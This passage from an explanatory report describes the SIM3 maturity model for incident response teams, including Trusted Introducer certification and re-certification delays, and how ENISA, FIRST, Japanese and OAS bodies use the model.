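In most cases SIM3 leaves the content of a parameter to the team. For instance, a team can choose which services to offer beyond handling incidents, as long as it has described them. Version 1 sets minimum content for only six parameters: service description, service levels, organisational framework, staff resilience, phones and internet presence.

Stikvoort explains that these exceptions are necessary because, without minimum content, teams could collect points for empty placeholders. For example, a formally approved policy that promises a reaction within one month would satisfy the wording of level 3 but be useless.

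The organisational framework (O-10) must at least bring together the team's mission and parameters O-1 to O-9, in one document or through references, which makes it the team's charter. The public description that the TI requires of accredited teams cannot be the whole charter, because it covers less and is meant to inform outsiders.

The 2023 text has two further minimum requirements. Secure information handling (P-11) must support the Traffic Light Protocol, which version 1 only advised. The process for working with peers (P-17) must define who those peers are and establish trusted two-way communication with them.

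Neither version has a rule for scoring an approved policy that misses its minimum. Presumably the policy cannot get a 3, but the auditor seems to decide whether it gets a 2 or a 0.

### Why there is no overall score

An assessment produces a list of levels, with comments, and a radar chart, a circle with one spoke for each parameter. Stikvoort's sample chart compares the response team of a large company with the draft certification levels of April 2010, showing where the team falls short.

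He accepts an average for each quadrant in presentations to management, provided the presenter explains how much detail it hides. He rejects an average across all four as misleading, because it suggests that one number can represent a team's maturity.

An overall average could hide serious weaknesses. Suppose one team scores 3 on all 44 parameters, while a second scores 4 on 33 of them and 0 on the other 11, which include emergency reachability and secure information handling. Both average 3. The Polish team should send its evidence to the first team, but would be taking a serious risk with the second. An overall average would also give processes more than twice the weight of people, because there are 17 process parameters and seven human ones.

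Quadrant averages have the same problem on a smaller scale. A team that scores 0 for emergency reachability and 3 for every other process still averages 2.8 for processes.

Organisations that use SIM3 to make decisions therefore work with profiles, which set a minimum for each parameter, so a high score for meetings cannot make up for a low one for confidentiality. *SIM3 & Mature Teams*, the foundation's slides (Kossakowski, Maj and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes profiles that set an entry threshold, such as the TI's, from those that lay out a path of growth, such as ENISA's.

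### Maturity, capability, capacity and results

The foundation's slides distinguish maturity from capability and capacity. A capability is an activity the team can perform, such as analysing malware, and it depends on having people with the right skills. Capacity is how much of that activity the team can handle at once before it runs out of people or equipment. The definitions come from FIRST's services framework, and TF-CSIRT's *De-Facto Standards for CSIRTs and other security teams* also includes versions of them.

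In the same framework, maturity is how effectively an organisation carries out a capability. It depends on the extent and quality of the organisation's policies and documentation, and on its ability to follow a set process. The Open CSIRT Foundation (2021) described maturing as a move away from word of mouth and ad hoc practices.

The Dutch team could have one of these qualities without the others. Suppose it has three members and an excellent procedure for copying disks, which its managers review every year. It is mature in this respect, but its capacity may be only one disk at a time, so the Polish hospital would have to wait if another victim called first. A team of twenty gifted analysts who keep everything in their heads has plenty of capability and capacity, but SIM3 would give it mostly 1s. The hospital might well get better help from this second team, though the team could lose much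 of its capability when its best analysts leave.

SIM3 assesses skills and staffing mostly through documents. The skillset description (H-3) measures whether the team has described the skills its jobs require, and the training parameters measure whether there is a policy or programme. Only the three-person minimum sets a number of staff, and it is very low. Kossakowski and colleagues put capacity and capability first, so they do not seem to regard maturity as a substitute for either.

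No parameter measures how many incidents a team resolved, how quickly it resolved them or how much damage it prevented. The service levels describe what the team promises, and the reporting parameters cover whether it sends figures to its managers and its constituency. A team could score well for reporting even if its figures showed it getting slower every year.

The definitions of maturity are thus broader than what the levels measure. Caleff's slides define it as how well a team "governs, documents, performs and measures" its function. The levels measure governing and documenting directly but performance only indirectly. The slides by Kossakowski and colleagues suggest why the designers expect governing and documenting to lead to better performance. They refer to a tradition of quality management dating back to the engineers Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming, in which an organisation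 plans a change, tries it out, checks the outcome and adopts what worked. Written procedures give the organisation something to check, and the feedback at level 4 completes this cycle.

This is plausible, and a written procedure surely helps when an experienced analyst resigns. But neither the standard nor the slides cite data showing that teams with higher scores resolve incidents faster or better.

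Level 4 comes closest to testing performance. In Caleff's model answers, a team scores 4 for its constituency definition if a periodic review checks how far the team serves that constituency. For detection tools, the review has to check whether they are sufficient. If the team promises a reply within two hours but takes three days, its own management might therefore discover this at level 4, whereas level 3 requires only the approved document.

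### Weaknesses the authors admit

Stikvoort conceded in 2015 that a few parameters are "reluctant to be mapped onto a specific Level", and the 2023 text repeats the point. Neither text names these parameters, but staff resilience is probably one of them. It depends on whether the team has three members, and a signature from the team's head doesn't change how many it has. The phone system is similar because what matters is whether it works.

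The authors accept these quirks to keep the model simple. If each parameter had its own scale, a team would have to learn 44 scales before it could assess itself. They have used the model since 2008 and still think the advantages far outweigh the drawbacks.

The other weakness they describe is more serious for anyone who relies on a score. If a team writes too many separate policy documents, it loses track of them, and they can become a "separate paper reality" with little connection to the daily work. Such documents are still approved, so they would score 3 under the wording of the levels. The advice is to build them into the wiki or other system that staff use every day.

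Stikvoort and colleagues also strongly recommend giving every document an expiry date and someone to maintain it, but SIM3 does not yet require this. A procedure that the head approved eight years ago for a ticket system the team has since replaced could therefore still count as level 3. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the document with how the analysts say they work, but Caleff's list of evidence for level 3 mentions only seeing the document.

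Caleff describes three ways for a team to raise its scores, which involve different amounts of paper.

- It can work through the parameters one at a time.
- It can write two main documents, a charter for most of the organisation parameters and a staff policy for most of the human ones, and deal with the rest individually.
- It can write a single handbook that covers everything.

Keeping the material in one handbook should reduce the risk that the documentation doesn't match what the team does. But if senior management has to approve the whole handbook, it also has to approve the details of tools and procedures. This slows small updates, and the text may fall behind practice again.

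Teams can score themselves with a free online tool. ENISA's version offers five ready-made answers for each question, one per level. Self-assessment is useful for finding gaps, but Caleff considers it less objective than the external assessment for TI certification. A team that assesses itself also has a reason to score generously, for example by counting something it has only discussed as a policy.

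### Versions and the one in force

Version 1 was in use from 2008 to 2022. Stikvoort wrote it with support from others, particularly Kossakowski. In 2009 and 2010, a TF-CSIRT working group helped prepare it for certification. TF-CSIRT adopted the model in May 2010 and launched certification that September.

Stikvoort counted over 100 European teams behind the decision, while the 2023 text says over 200. The lower figure is more likely, since the TI directory listed barely 200 teams even at the end of 2014. Both figures refer to members of a community that adopted the model, not to teams that had used it.

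The copyright holders allow anyone to use the model but ask people who want to change it to contact the Open CSIRT Foundation first. They want to avoid competing versions and look-alikes, because a score is more informative when everyone measures the same thing.

The interim version 2, dated 1 January 2023, fills the gap at O-6 with a public media policy, bringing the total to 45 parameters. The policy covers how the team deals with the press and social media, including during a crisis. The idea probably came from ENISA. According to ENISA's *CSIRTs Maturity*, its own framework for national teams added a parameter of that name to the 44 then in SIM3.

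Stikvoort and colleagues consider the two versions compatible apart from O-6 and describe the other changes as new names and better wording, but some of the new wording could affect a score. A team that does not support the Traffic Light Protocol could get a 3 for secure information handling under version 1 but would now miss the minimum. This makes no difference to TI members, because accredited teams have to support the protocol anyway. The training requirement is now easier to meet, because version 1 asked for external technical training and the new text also accepts internal courses.

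O-6 does not affect them either. The 2023 text tells auditors to leave it out for TI certification, and the foundation's online tool sets its required level to 0 in the TI profile, so a team that wants certification must still satisfy 44 parameters.

The version was called interim because fundamental additions were planned for 2024, mainly for other kinds of security team, such as operations centres that monitor networks, teams that deal with flaws in a company's products, and centres that share threat information within an industry. The work has taken longer than planned. The programme in TF-CSIRT's *Joint Regional Symposium Europe, Feb. 2026, Jerez de la Frontera (Spain)* includes a talk by Stikvoort on extending SIM3 to these teams. In July 2026 TF-CSIRT still listed the interim text as the current version and announced a full version 2 for later in the year. It does not seem to have appeared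 by early October, so the interim version remains in force.

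## Certification: minimum levels, audit and vote

Certification is the only Trusted Introducer (TI) status for which outsiders routinely visit a team and examine how it works. They check its documents and practices against minimum SIM3 levels for 44 parameters, and the TF-CSIRT steering committee votes on their report. If the Dutch team in the hospital example held a certificate, the Polish team would know that an auditor had read the Dutch team's confidentiality rules and seen that its head had approved them.

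### From invitation to vote

A team can apply for certification once it has met its obligations as an accredited member for eight months. According to TF-CSIRT, it must also have two representatives and have updated its entry within the past four months. The Open CSIRT Foundation's *Invitation Package for TI "Certified" Status* (2025) describes the steps after the application.

1. The TI invites the team, which has 28 days to return a signed form. The team becomes a certification candidate on the date given in the TI's acknowledgement.
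2. Two members of the TI staff, the primary and secondary SIM3 auditors, oversee the process from beginning to end.
3. The team shows its documents to the auditor directly. It does not upload them to the TI's website, because many are too sensitive for the other members to see.
4. The auditor holds a full-day workshop at the team's premises. Most of the day goes on unresolved questions and on the level of each parameter.
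5. The auditor draws up a list of gaps. The team closes them and sends proof, while the auditor answers questions and acts as a coach.
6. Once the material meets the minimum levels, the auditor writes a report and lets the team comment on it. The report then goes to the steering committee, which may ask more questions before it votes.

The final report is due within 13 months of the acknowledgement, not counting delays caused by the TI. If a team runs late, the committee considers its reasons and either extends the deadline or returns the team to accredited status immediately. A return to accredited status counts as a failed invitation, and the TI normally sends a team no more than two invitations in 12 months.

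The foundation concedes that an assessment could rest on documents alone, but it still holds the workshop. This is sensible, because the workshop is probably the auditor's best chance to notice if the analysts don't work the way their documents describe. But an eight-hour day allows only about 11 minutes for each parameter, so the auditor can't look closely at many of them.

During certification, the team learns what is missing and has most of a year to fix it, so few teams should fail at the vote. This fits the purpose given by the Open CSIRT Foundation (2019), to help teams raise their maturity. Two of the TI's logs of status changes, covering February to July 2024 (Trusted Introducer, 2024) and January to mid-May 2025 (Trusted Introducer, 2025), record nine first certifications, six re-certifications and one refusal. The refused team was SUNET CERT, from the Swedish university network,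 and the log does not include a reason.

Delay is a more common problem than refusal. Of the six teams that became certification candidates between February and July 2024, only three met the 13-month limit. GOVCERT.LU took almost eight months, CERTBI ten and NESTOR eleven. The Dutch team IBD took 24. After two years, HWG-CERT, from Italy, was still missing from the list of certified teams, and CDC AEC, from the Czech Republic, was still a candidate.

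The 15 approvals in the two logs fell on only four dates, so the committee evidently decides in batches, and a finished report may have to wait for the next batch.

A first certification costs a European team EUR 1,800 in the first year and EUR 800 in each of the next two. With the accreditation fee of EUR 1,200 a year, the total over three years is EUR 7,000. A team that gives up its certificate early still owes the certification fees for the full period. Re-certification costs EUR 800 a year, with no set-up fee. For teams outside Europe, the Middle East and Mediterranean Africa, the invitation package lists higher set-up fees, while according to TF-CSIRT's website they pay the same fees as European teams but are expected to cover the travel costs.

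These prices are low for an audit. The EUR 3,400 in certification fees has to cover the workshop, months of coaching and a written report, but would pay for perhaps three days of a consultant's time. Either somebody subsidises the work or the audit cannot be very thorough.

### The profile of 5 May 2010

The Trusted Introducer published the minimum levels in a short document in May 2010. The table lists the document's 44 parameters by required level.

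| Minimum level | Organisation | Human | Tools | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Service description | – | – | Audit and feedback |
| 3 | Mandate, constituency, authority, responsibility, service levels, participation in CSIRT systems, organisational framework | Code of conduct, staff resilience, technical training, external networking | Shared messaging, incident tracking | Escalation to management, press office and lawyers; specific incident types; emergency reachability; secure information handling; outreach; reporting to the constituency |
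| 2 | Security policy | Skillset description, staff development, soft skills training | Information sources; resilient voice calls, messaging and internet access; resolution toolset | Prevention, detection, resolution, internet presence, information sources, reporting to management, meetings, work with peers |
| 1 | Incident classification | – | IT assets, prevention toolset, detection toolset | – |
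| Mean | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Certification requires at least level 4 on two of the 44 SIM3 parameters, level 3 on 21, level 2 on 17 and level 1 on four, for a mean minimum of 2.48. A certified team can therefore leave the 21 parameters with minimums below level 3 without formal approval.

There seems to be no later public version. The foundation treats a copy labelled "mkIV" on the members' website as authoritative. That copy may be the 2010 text or a revision, so individual levels could have changed.

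The profile sets its strictest minimums for who a team is and how outsiders can deal with it. Mandate, constituency, authority and responsibility all need level 3, as do emergency reachability and secure information handling. Minimums for technical work are lower, at level 2 for the detection and resolution processes and level 1 for the detection toolset. Incident classification also needs only level 1, although the profile strongly recommends using a scheme in reports to management.

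In the hospital example, a certified Dutch team must have an approved policy on who may see the hospital's evidence, but its general procedure for resolving incidents, including how to copy a server's disk, can be a wiki page that nobody has approved. The level 3 minimum for specific incident types partly makes up for this, if the team treats hijacked servers as one of those types. Working with peers needs only level 2, which is odd because TF-CSIRT exists to help teams work together.

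The technical minimums are probably low because the profile has to suit very different teams. Kossakowski and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum levels with high assurance that apply to every kind of team. A team that only coordinates may own no detection tools, but like every team it needs a mandate. The drawback is that the certificate is least informative about technical ability, which the hospital needs most once the team has answered its call.

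The profile adds practical demands to three parameters:

- **Service description (O-5):** the team must publish a complete RFC 2350 description in English, and the TI regularly tests the main contact details.
- **External networking (H-7):** the team must send someone to at least three out of nine consecutive TI meetings.
- **Internet presence (P-10):** the team must handle mail sent to its security@, cert@ and abuse@ addresses, which the TI also tests.

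Accredited teams are only advised to attend meetings and answer reaction tests. Certification makes both expectations firmer, and the meeting rule makes personal contact part of a formal assessment. The profile does not state how quickly a team must answer a test or what happens if it doesn't answer.

Other requirements take little effort. Accreditation automatically gives a team level 3 for participation in CSIRT systems (O-9). The TI also supplies sample documents for four parameters, including its own code of practice as a model code of conduct.

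Both slow teams could become accredited, but certification would exclude the one that promises a reply within three working days, because SIM3 allows at most two. The team that promises a reply within two hours but takes three days could still pass, because service levels (O-7) need only level 3 and the profile does not require anyone to compare promised reply times with actual ones. That team is more likely to be found out than when it was only accredited, since the TI tests its contact details and the auditor might ask to see old tickets.

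### A team with level 3 everywhere

Suppose the Dutch team scores 3 on all 44 parameters. Its total of 132 points is 23 more than the sum of the minimum levels, but it still fails because it needs a 4 for its service description (O-5) and its audit and feedback process (P-8).

The head of the team has already approved both documents, so improving them would not help. The team still lacks a regular check authorised by someone more senior.

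1. The company's security director signs a new paragraph in the team's charter. It orders a yearly review and names O-5 and P-8 as part of its scope.
2. The company's audit department carries out the first review. It compares the published service description with what the team actually offers, and checks whether the team has done the self-assessments or audits that its own process requires.
3. The auditors send their findings to the team, and its head discusses them with the director.
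4. The team shows the SIM3 auditor the charter, the findings and a record of the discussion.

The two scores then rise to 4 and the total to 134. A company with an audit department could probably do this in a few weeks, well within the time allowed. A three-person university team might find it harder, because it first has to get a senior manager interested in its documentation. Both teams must also meet the practical demands, which a score of 3 doesn't guarantee. For example, a team could score 3 with a service description that exists only in Dutch.

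The choice of these two parameters makes some sense. The service description is the document outsiders rely on, and a team whose managers make sure it audits itself is more likely to notice when its other documents are out of date.

A second team that meets every minimum exactly passes with only 109 points. The hospital might still prefer the first team, even before that team fixes anything, because its procedures for detecting and resolving incidents have formal approval and the second team's may not. The public list shows only each team's status, so the hospital could not use it to compare their scores.

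### How many teams are certified

TF-CSIRT's list as of 12 July 2026 contains 66 teams, of which 52 are certified and 14 are re-certification candidates (certified teams undergoing a repeat audit). An older Trusted Introducer copy of the list, from around mid-2024, has 53 teams. Only one of those, the Swedish team UmU IRT, seems to have left the list since then, assuming a few apparent name changes are real.

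Poland has the most teams on the 2026 list, with eight, followed by the Czech Republic and the Netherlands with six each. Mauritius and South Korea are the only listed countries outside Europe, unless Cyprus is also counted as non-European.

Certified teams remain accredited, and TF-CSIRT's totals for accredited teams appear to include them. By those totals, 10% of full members were certified at the end of 2014, 16% at the end of 2020 and 15% at the end of 2023. A current total is harder to find, but TF-CSIRT's voting record lists a quorum of 106 teams for a vote in September 2024. If that was a third of the full membership, as quorums appear to have been since late 2021, TF-CSIRT had about 318 full members. Assuming some growth since then, between a sixth and a fifth of full members are probably on the certified list today.

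The number of listed teams is also uncertain. TF-CSIRT's figures for the end of 2023 imply that 202 teams were only listed, 255 were accredited but not certified, and 46 were certified. On 6 August 2026, the first 53 entries in TF-CSIRT's directory included 35 full members, of which 32 had no certificate and three were on the certified list. The other 18 entries suggest that about a third of the directory is still only listed, but the sample is too small to give a reliable total.

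When its own team became certified, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published totals that differ from TF-CSIRT's. It listed 180 listed teams, 512 accredited teams and 47 certified teams, which add up to 739, but it also said the whole community was "more than 500". The 512 is probably the size of the whole directory. Even so, subtracting the 180 listed teams leaves 332 full members, about 30 more than TF-CSIRT counted at the end of 2023, so TF-CSIRT's figures seem safer to use.

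Most accredited teams do not seek certification, probably because they gain little from it within the community. It brings no additional votes, and no services are reserved for certified teams yet, though some may be in the future. TF-CSIRT describes it as "extra branding" that a team can show to its constituents, funders and partners, and aims it at teams with a reason to have their maturity measured independently. The lack of a certificate is therefore weak evidence against a team, which may never have been asked for one.

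Certified teams can overstate what the certificate shows. INCIBE's announcement says the certificate validates the team's capacity to provide services "with a high level of quality and excellence". SIM3's only test of capacity is its three-person minimum, and it does not measure the quality of a team's response.

### Re-certification and its delays

A certificate lasts three years. The team can start re-certification 27 months after its last successful audit and should finish by month 36. The auditor holds a half-day workshop and checks whether the team still meets the minimum levels after any changes to its mandate, budget, constituency or internal organisation.

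The Trusted Introducer's *CSIRT.CZ* shows the process working more or less as intended for the Czech national team. The team joined the directory in 2008, became accredited in 2011 and was certified in November 2018, after 11 months as a candidate. Its first re-certification took six months, from June to December 2021, and ended three weeks late. The next one began in May 2024, and by July 2026 the team was certified again.

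On 12 July 2026, four of the 14 re-certification candidates had been waiting more than nine months: NORDUnet CERT and WienCERT for about 17 months, the Belgian team PXS-CSIRT for two years and eight months, and the Polish team CERT PSE for more than four years. WienCERT may have waited longer, because the 2024 list dates its candidacy to December 2020 and the 2026 list dates it to February 2025, with no explanation in either list for the change.

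Most teams are eventually certified. Of the 14 candidates on the 2024 list, ten were certified again by July 2026, assuming CERT-TICY is CERT-Yoroi under a new name. Three were listed as candidates, and UmU IRT was no longer listed.

Neither the TI nor TF-CSIRT seems to have published a reason for the delays. The pandemic may explain some of them, because three of the longest waits on the 2024 list began between December 2020 and June 2021, when on-site workshops were difficult. But CSIRT.CZ completed its re-certification in that period. The change of host in 2022 is another possible cause. CERT PSE, PGE-CERT and UmU IRT became candidates that May, four months before the foundation took over the service, and only PGE-CERT has clearly been re-certified since.

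A shortage of auditors seems at least as likely. Eight teams became re-certification candidates on the same day, 13 February 2026, although their first certificates date from different years between 2010 and 2023. This suggests that the TI starts re-certifications when it has time for them. Eight workshops in nine months is also a lot for a small staff. The foundation is training more auditors, and TF-CSIRT has announced a three-day course for November 2026.

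The teams may also be slow to close their gaps. DFN-CERT became a candidate in June 2021 and was still waiting in mid-2024, although it has since passed. It probably understood the procedure, since the TI's mail now goes to its company's office in Hamburg.

Under the foundation's rules, a team that misses its deadline keeps its place only if the steering committee grants an extension. The committee has therefore either extended the deadline for these four teams, perhaps several times, or not enforced it.

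A team that has been a re-certification candidate for years once met the profile, but its status doesn't show that it still does. Like any accredited team, it has to keep its contact details up to date. If the 27-month rule already applied in 2022, CERT PSE passed its last audit no later than February 2020. Its whole staff could have changed since then. The Polish hospital should treat such a team as an accredited one with a good record.

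It can also be hard to tell when a certified team was last audited, because the list gives the date of its first certificate, not its latest audit. CERT.at passed its re-certification in January 2025 but appears as certified since February 2018. SURFcert appears as certified since August 2023, so its first three-year term had six weeks left when TF-CSIRT published the July list. It may already have passed re-certification or may not have started. The history on each team's directory page should settle this, since it dates every change of status.

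## Other uses of SIM3: EU national teams, FIRST and networks outside Europe

Other organisations besides TF-CSIRT use SIM3 and set their own minimum levels. TF-CSIRT's notice for an auditor course in March 2026 lists ENISA, FIRST, the Nippon CSIRT Association in Japan and the Organization of American States (OAS) among the other users. A team can therefore meet one organisation's minimums and fail another's with the same scores.

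### ENISA's three tiers for national teams

EU law requires every member state to designate at least one CSIRT, and these teams work together in the CSIRTs Network. ENISA has defined three tiers for them: Basic, Intermediate and Advanced. *ENISA CSIRT Maturity Framework* (Dufkova, Stikvoort and colleagues, 2022) gives the current minimum levels. A team that misses even one Basic minimum is "Under-basic".

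Basic covers what a national team needs to handle incidents jointly with others, such as an approved mandate and a working incident process. Intermediate mainly adds the requirement that a level above the team regularly checks most of the organisation parameters. Advanced is for teams that also reliably exchange early warnings and information about threats and vulnerabilities with other national teams.

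| Parameter | TI certification | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate (O-1) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Authority (O-3) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Service description (O-5) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Incident classification (O-8) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical training (H-5) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Incident resolution process (P-6) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency reachability (P-9) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
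| Secure information handling (P-11) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Trusted Introducer (TI) certification does not correspond to any of these tiers. A certified team that only just meets TI's published minimum levels would be Under-basic, because it falls short on five parameters: public media policy, incident classification, the prevention and detection toolsets, and reporting to management. It could fix four of these by documenting them and the fifth by getting approval from the head of the team. A national team at Intermediate meets every TI minimum except the one for technical training.

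The higher levels for mandate and authority reflect the position of a national team. A company's team works on its employer's systems, while a national team serves outside organisations and usually has little power to enter or change their systems. Dufkova and colleagues argue that such a team should always get its mandate from the government or legislation. Its authority also has to come from above, or nobody senior will support the team when it uses its powers.

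Suppose Portugal's national team tells the university in the hospital example to preserve its login records, and the university asks what authority the team has to give this instruction. At level 3, the team could point to a document that only its head has signed. At level 4, someone above the head regularly reviews the team's authority, or a law defines it.

A clear law earns a team level 4 for mandate almost automatically, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 may reflect a parliament's work more than the team's. If the law is vague, Dufkova and colleagues advise the team to start from the law and define its authority more precisely itself.

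Advanced also requires level 4 for the detection and resolution processes, while TI certification requires only level 2. Advanced is therefore more informative about a team's technical work than a TI certificate, although level 4 still does not show how many incidents the team can handle at once.

The present levels are much higher than the original ones. *ENISA CSIRT maturity assessment model* (ENISA, 2019) set Advanced at roughly the level of TI certification and suggested that teams reach it within five years. The 2022 revision raised the sum of the Basic minimums from 70 to 96, not counting the new media policy parameter, and the sum for Advanced from 126 to 153. The TI's minimums add up to 109. These totals are of little use for judging any one team, but they show how far Advanced has moved above certification.

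Dufkova and colleagues attribute the increase to the progress of the network's teams over the previous four years and to the coming NIS2 Directive, the EU's revised cybersecurity law. At Basic, 22 of the 26 extra points are for tools and processes, where unwritten staff knowledge had often been enough. The explanatory text does not fully match the new levels. It still states that no human parameter needs more than level 3, while the table of minimums requires level 4 at Advanced for staff resilience and staff development.

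*Global CSIRT Maturity Framework* (Duijnhoven, van Schie and Stikvoort, 2021) adopted ENISA's tiers for national teams worldwide, ten months before ENISA raised the minimums. It presumably still has the lower minimums, so a team that claims the Intermediate tier should also name the edition it used.

### What a peer reviewer sees

A national team first scores itself with ENISA's online tool. It can then ask for a peer review, in which an experienced member of another team goes through the result. *ENISA Maturity Evaluation Methodology for CSIRTs* (ENISA, 2019) set out the original procedure, which worked as follows.

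1. The team scored all 44 parameters and signed the result.
2. It proposed three to five possible reviewers to ENISA, which acted as matchmaker. A reviewer needed at least five years of practical experience and ideally knew SIM3 from working for a certified team. The team could also ask for an expert from ENISA.
3. The reviewer discussed 17 fixed parameters with the team, including mandate, staff resilience, emergency reachability and secure information handling.
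4. The reviewer also checked every parameter for which the team claimed level 4.
5. The team commented on a draft report, and the final version went to ENISA.

For scores up to level 3, the reviewer accepted the signature of the team's management and did not check that the documents existed. ENISA considered this check unnecessary in a closed circle of trust. It argued that a team found not to have the documents would lose all trust, and that no team that depended on the others would risk this.

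This argument works better against lies than against mistakes. Suppose the head of the Portuguese national team believes that a predecessor approved the confidentiality rules, but nobody ever did. The head honestly signs for level 3, and the reviewer accepts that rating. A TI auditor would ask to see the approved document and find that it doesn't exist.

Even for level 4, the reviewer only had to confirm that a process of higher-level checks existed and that it was above the team's own management. The review did not cover the results of those checks, so the reviewer could confirm a 4 for a team whose last three internal audits had all found the same serious fault.

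The 2022 revision replaced this method with one that has more guidance and better tools. Dufkova and colleagues expected it to be easier to use and to produce better and more consistent results. Teams now have a report template and a spreadsheet with a column for naming the document, screenshot or wiki page that supports each score. For level 4, a team can also expect the reviewer to ask for one of its audit reports and what followed from it.

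The new framework also recommends that the reviewer visit in person and that both sides learn the model beforehand. The visit is meant partly to build trust for later cooperation, so the review is useful even if no score changes. The draft of NIS2 included its own peer review, so Dufkova and colleagues urged ENISA and the network to align their next round of reviews with it to avoid duplicate work.

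### Legal duties under NIS2

The NIS2 Directive, adopted by the EU in December 2022, imposes duties on national teams regardless of their SIM3 scores. Most of these duties date from the first NIS Directive of 2016, whose requirements ENISA quotes in full in its maturity assessment model. A team must have several ways to be contacted at all times, with no single point of failure. It must also have enough staff to be available at all times, secure premises, redundant systems and a backup workspace.

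Dufkova and colleagues matched the corresponding articles of the NIS2 draft to SIM3 parameters. They matched the duties on communications to the parameters for shared messaging and for resilient phones, messaging and internet access, and the duty on staffing to the parameter for staff resilience. SIM3 did not explicitly cover secure premises or a backup workspace, so the plan was to add both to the description of the security policy parameter.

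Even where a legal duty and a SIM3 parameter cover the same subject, their requirements differ. The law requires a team to be available, while Basic requires at least three members and a written arrangement for absences, which doesn't need formal approval. A team could therefore reach Basic and still break the law because nobody answers at night, or meet all its legal duties and be Under-basic because it has never written down how often it meets.

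A team's tier does not affect its place in the CSIRTs Network either. The team is a member because its government designated it, and taking part is one of its legal tasks. ENISA offers the tiers as guidance. Dufkova and colleagues suggest that communities of national teams could make the Basic or Intermediate tier a condition of membership, but the EU's network cannot easily exclude a team that a member state has appointed.

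The peer reviews in NIS2 are separate from those between teams. Under Article 19 of the final directive, experts from at least two other member states review a country's cybersecurity arrangements, which can include the operational capabilities of its CSIRTs. Participation is voluntary. Each member state must have a CSIRT that meets the legal requirements, but the directive does not require the team to have a SIM3 score.

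### FIRST's entry threshold

FIRST had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). It uses SIM3 to help decide whom to admit, but FIRST (2023) sets minimum levels for only 11 parameters:

- **Level 3:** mandate, constituency, authority, responsibility, service description, organisational framework and escalation to management.
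- **Level 2:** code of conduct, staff resilience, external networking and secure information handling.

A candidate for FIRST membership needs two member teams as sponsors. It scores itself online, and its primary sponsor reviews the scores and makes a site visit, which takes about a day and can be done by video call. This sponsor must also discuss trust with the candidate and judge whether it would be an asset to FIRST. Both sponsors then write letters of support. The application goes to a committee and to the existing members, who can object, before the board votes. FIRST estimates that the whole process takes about seven months.

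A team must reach the minimum score to be admitted, but even a high score does not guarantee admission. The same sponsor advises the candidate, checks its scores and recommends it for membership, which gives the sponsor a reason to be lenient. But the sponsor's name is on the recommendation letter, so its reputation could suffer if the new member turns out badly.

FIRST's earlier guide to site visits, from 2020, states that their primary purpose is to protect the confidentiality of information that members share. Surprisingly, secure information handling needs only level 2, which a team can reach with a wiki page that its head has never approved. Sponsors do not have to discuss the Traffic Light Protocol during the visit, although the application form asks candidates how they use it. Emergency reachability also has no minimum level, but the form requires an emergency phone number.

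If the Dutch team in the hospital example had joined FIRST under these rules, the Polish team would know that the Dutch team had an approved mandate and had written down how it handles confidential reports, but not how quickly it responds or whether it can preserve a disk.

The threshold is probably low because FIRST admits very different teams from all over the world. Some deal with flaws in their company's products rather than defend a network, so FIRST has reworded the 11 parameters for them. The minimums took effect on 1 November 2021, and teams that joined earlier presumably never had to meet them.

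### Japan and the Americas

The Nippon CSIRT Association (NCA) uses SIM3 to help its members improve. The association had over 300 member teams in 2021, according to Duijnhoven and colleagues, and TF-CSIRT's course notice now mentions more than 500. ENISA's sources for its tiers included recommendations to NCA members on using the model, which suggests that members score themselves voluntarily. The score does not seem to affect membership.

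Komura's (2020) Japanese talk, *なんちゃってCSIRTを抜け出したい* (roughly, "I want to stop being a CSIRT in name only"), described teams that have settled little beyond who their members are and how to contact them. These teams have not reviewed their set-up since they began, and they plan to work out a response once an incident happens. Komura presented SIM3 as a way for such a team to assess its current maturity, and emphasised that the team does not need to reach level 4 on every parameter.

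The OAS launched its own profile in Mexico City in March 2025, with British funding. Its *CSIRTAmericas Baseline* describes the profile as a framework that teams of any size or sector, public or private, can use to assess and improve their readiness. At the same event, assessors applied SIM3 to CERT-MX, the team of Mexico's National Guard.

The OAS has also trained its own auditors. According to its *SIM3 Colombia Auditor Certification Program*, members of its CSIRTAmericas network who pass the exam join a group of auditors that supports other teams in the region. The course included a trial of the new profile on the Colombian aviation sector's response team. The baseline appears to be only a guide for improvement, since neither announcement links it to membership.

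### Self-assessment, peer review and audit

| Use of SIM3 | Who establishes the score | What the score decides |
|---|---|---|
| TI certification | TI auditors | Whether an accredited team can become certified |
| ENISA's tiers | The team, then a reviewer from another team | Nothing formal; guides improvement |
| FIRST membership | The team, then its primary sponsor | Whether an application can go ahead |
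| Nippon CSIRT Association | Probably the team itself | Nothing formal; guides improvement |
| OAS baseline | The team itself or regional auditors | Apparently nothing formal; guides improvement |

Self-assessment takes few resources, but even an honest team can easily misread the levels. Dufkova and colleagues give the example of a team whose head sends senior management a yearly report that refers to seven SIM3 parameters. The team might give itself a 4 for all seven, but it shouldn't, because management has not ordered a review and gives no feedback. ENISA concluded in its 2019 methodology that self-assessment mainly helps the team itself and leaves other teams unsure how mature it is.

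A peer reviewer who knows the model should catch this mistake. Peer reviewers may be at least as expert as auditors. ENISA wanted reviewers with five years of experience, while the Open CSIRT Foundation's three-day auditor course requires three years, experience inside the response team community and a final exam.

The larger differences are in the evidence required and the assessor's independence. A TI auditor covers all 44 parameters and asks for the approved documents. The original peer review always covered 17, mostly through discussion. The reviewed team also proposed its own reviewers, who might need its help in the next incident or have it review their team a year later. This makes it awkward for reviewers to give low scores, but it also gives them a practical reason, which a professional auditor may not have, to find out what the other team can really do.

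Self-assessment is often good enough when a score only guides improvement, because a team that exaggerates mostly misleads itself. When a score decides admission, a candidate gains by exaggerating and the other members bear the risk, so someone else should check the evidence. FIRST and the TI both check candidates' evidence, though FIRST's check is much lighter.

The results also differ in who can see them. The Polish hospital's team can look up whether another team is certified or belongs to FIRST. Under the 2019 method, a peer reviewer's report on a national team went to ENISA, so the hospital would probably have to ask the Portuguese team which tier it had reached.

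## Formal assessment compared with personal acquaintance

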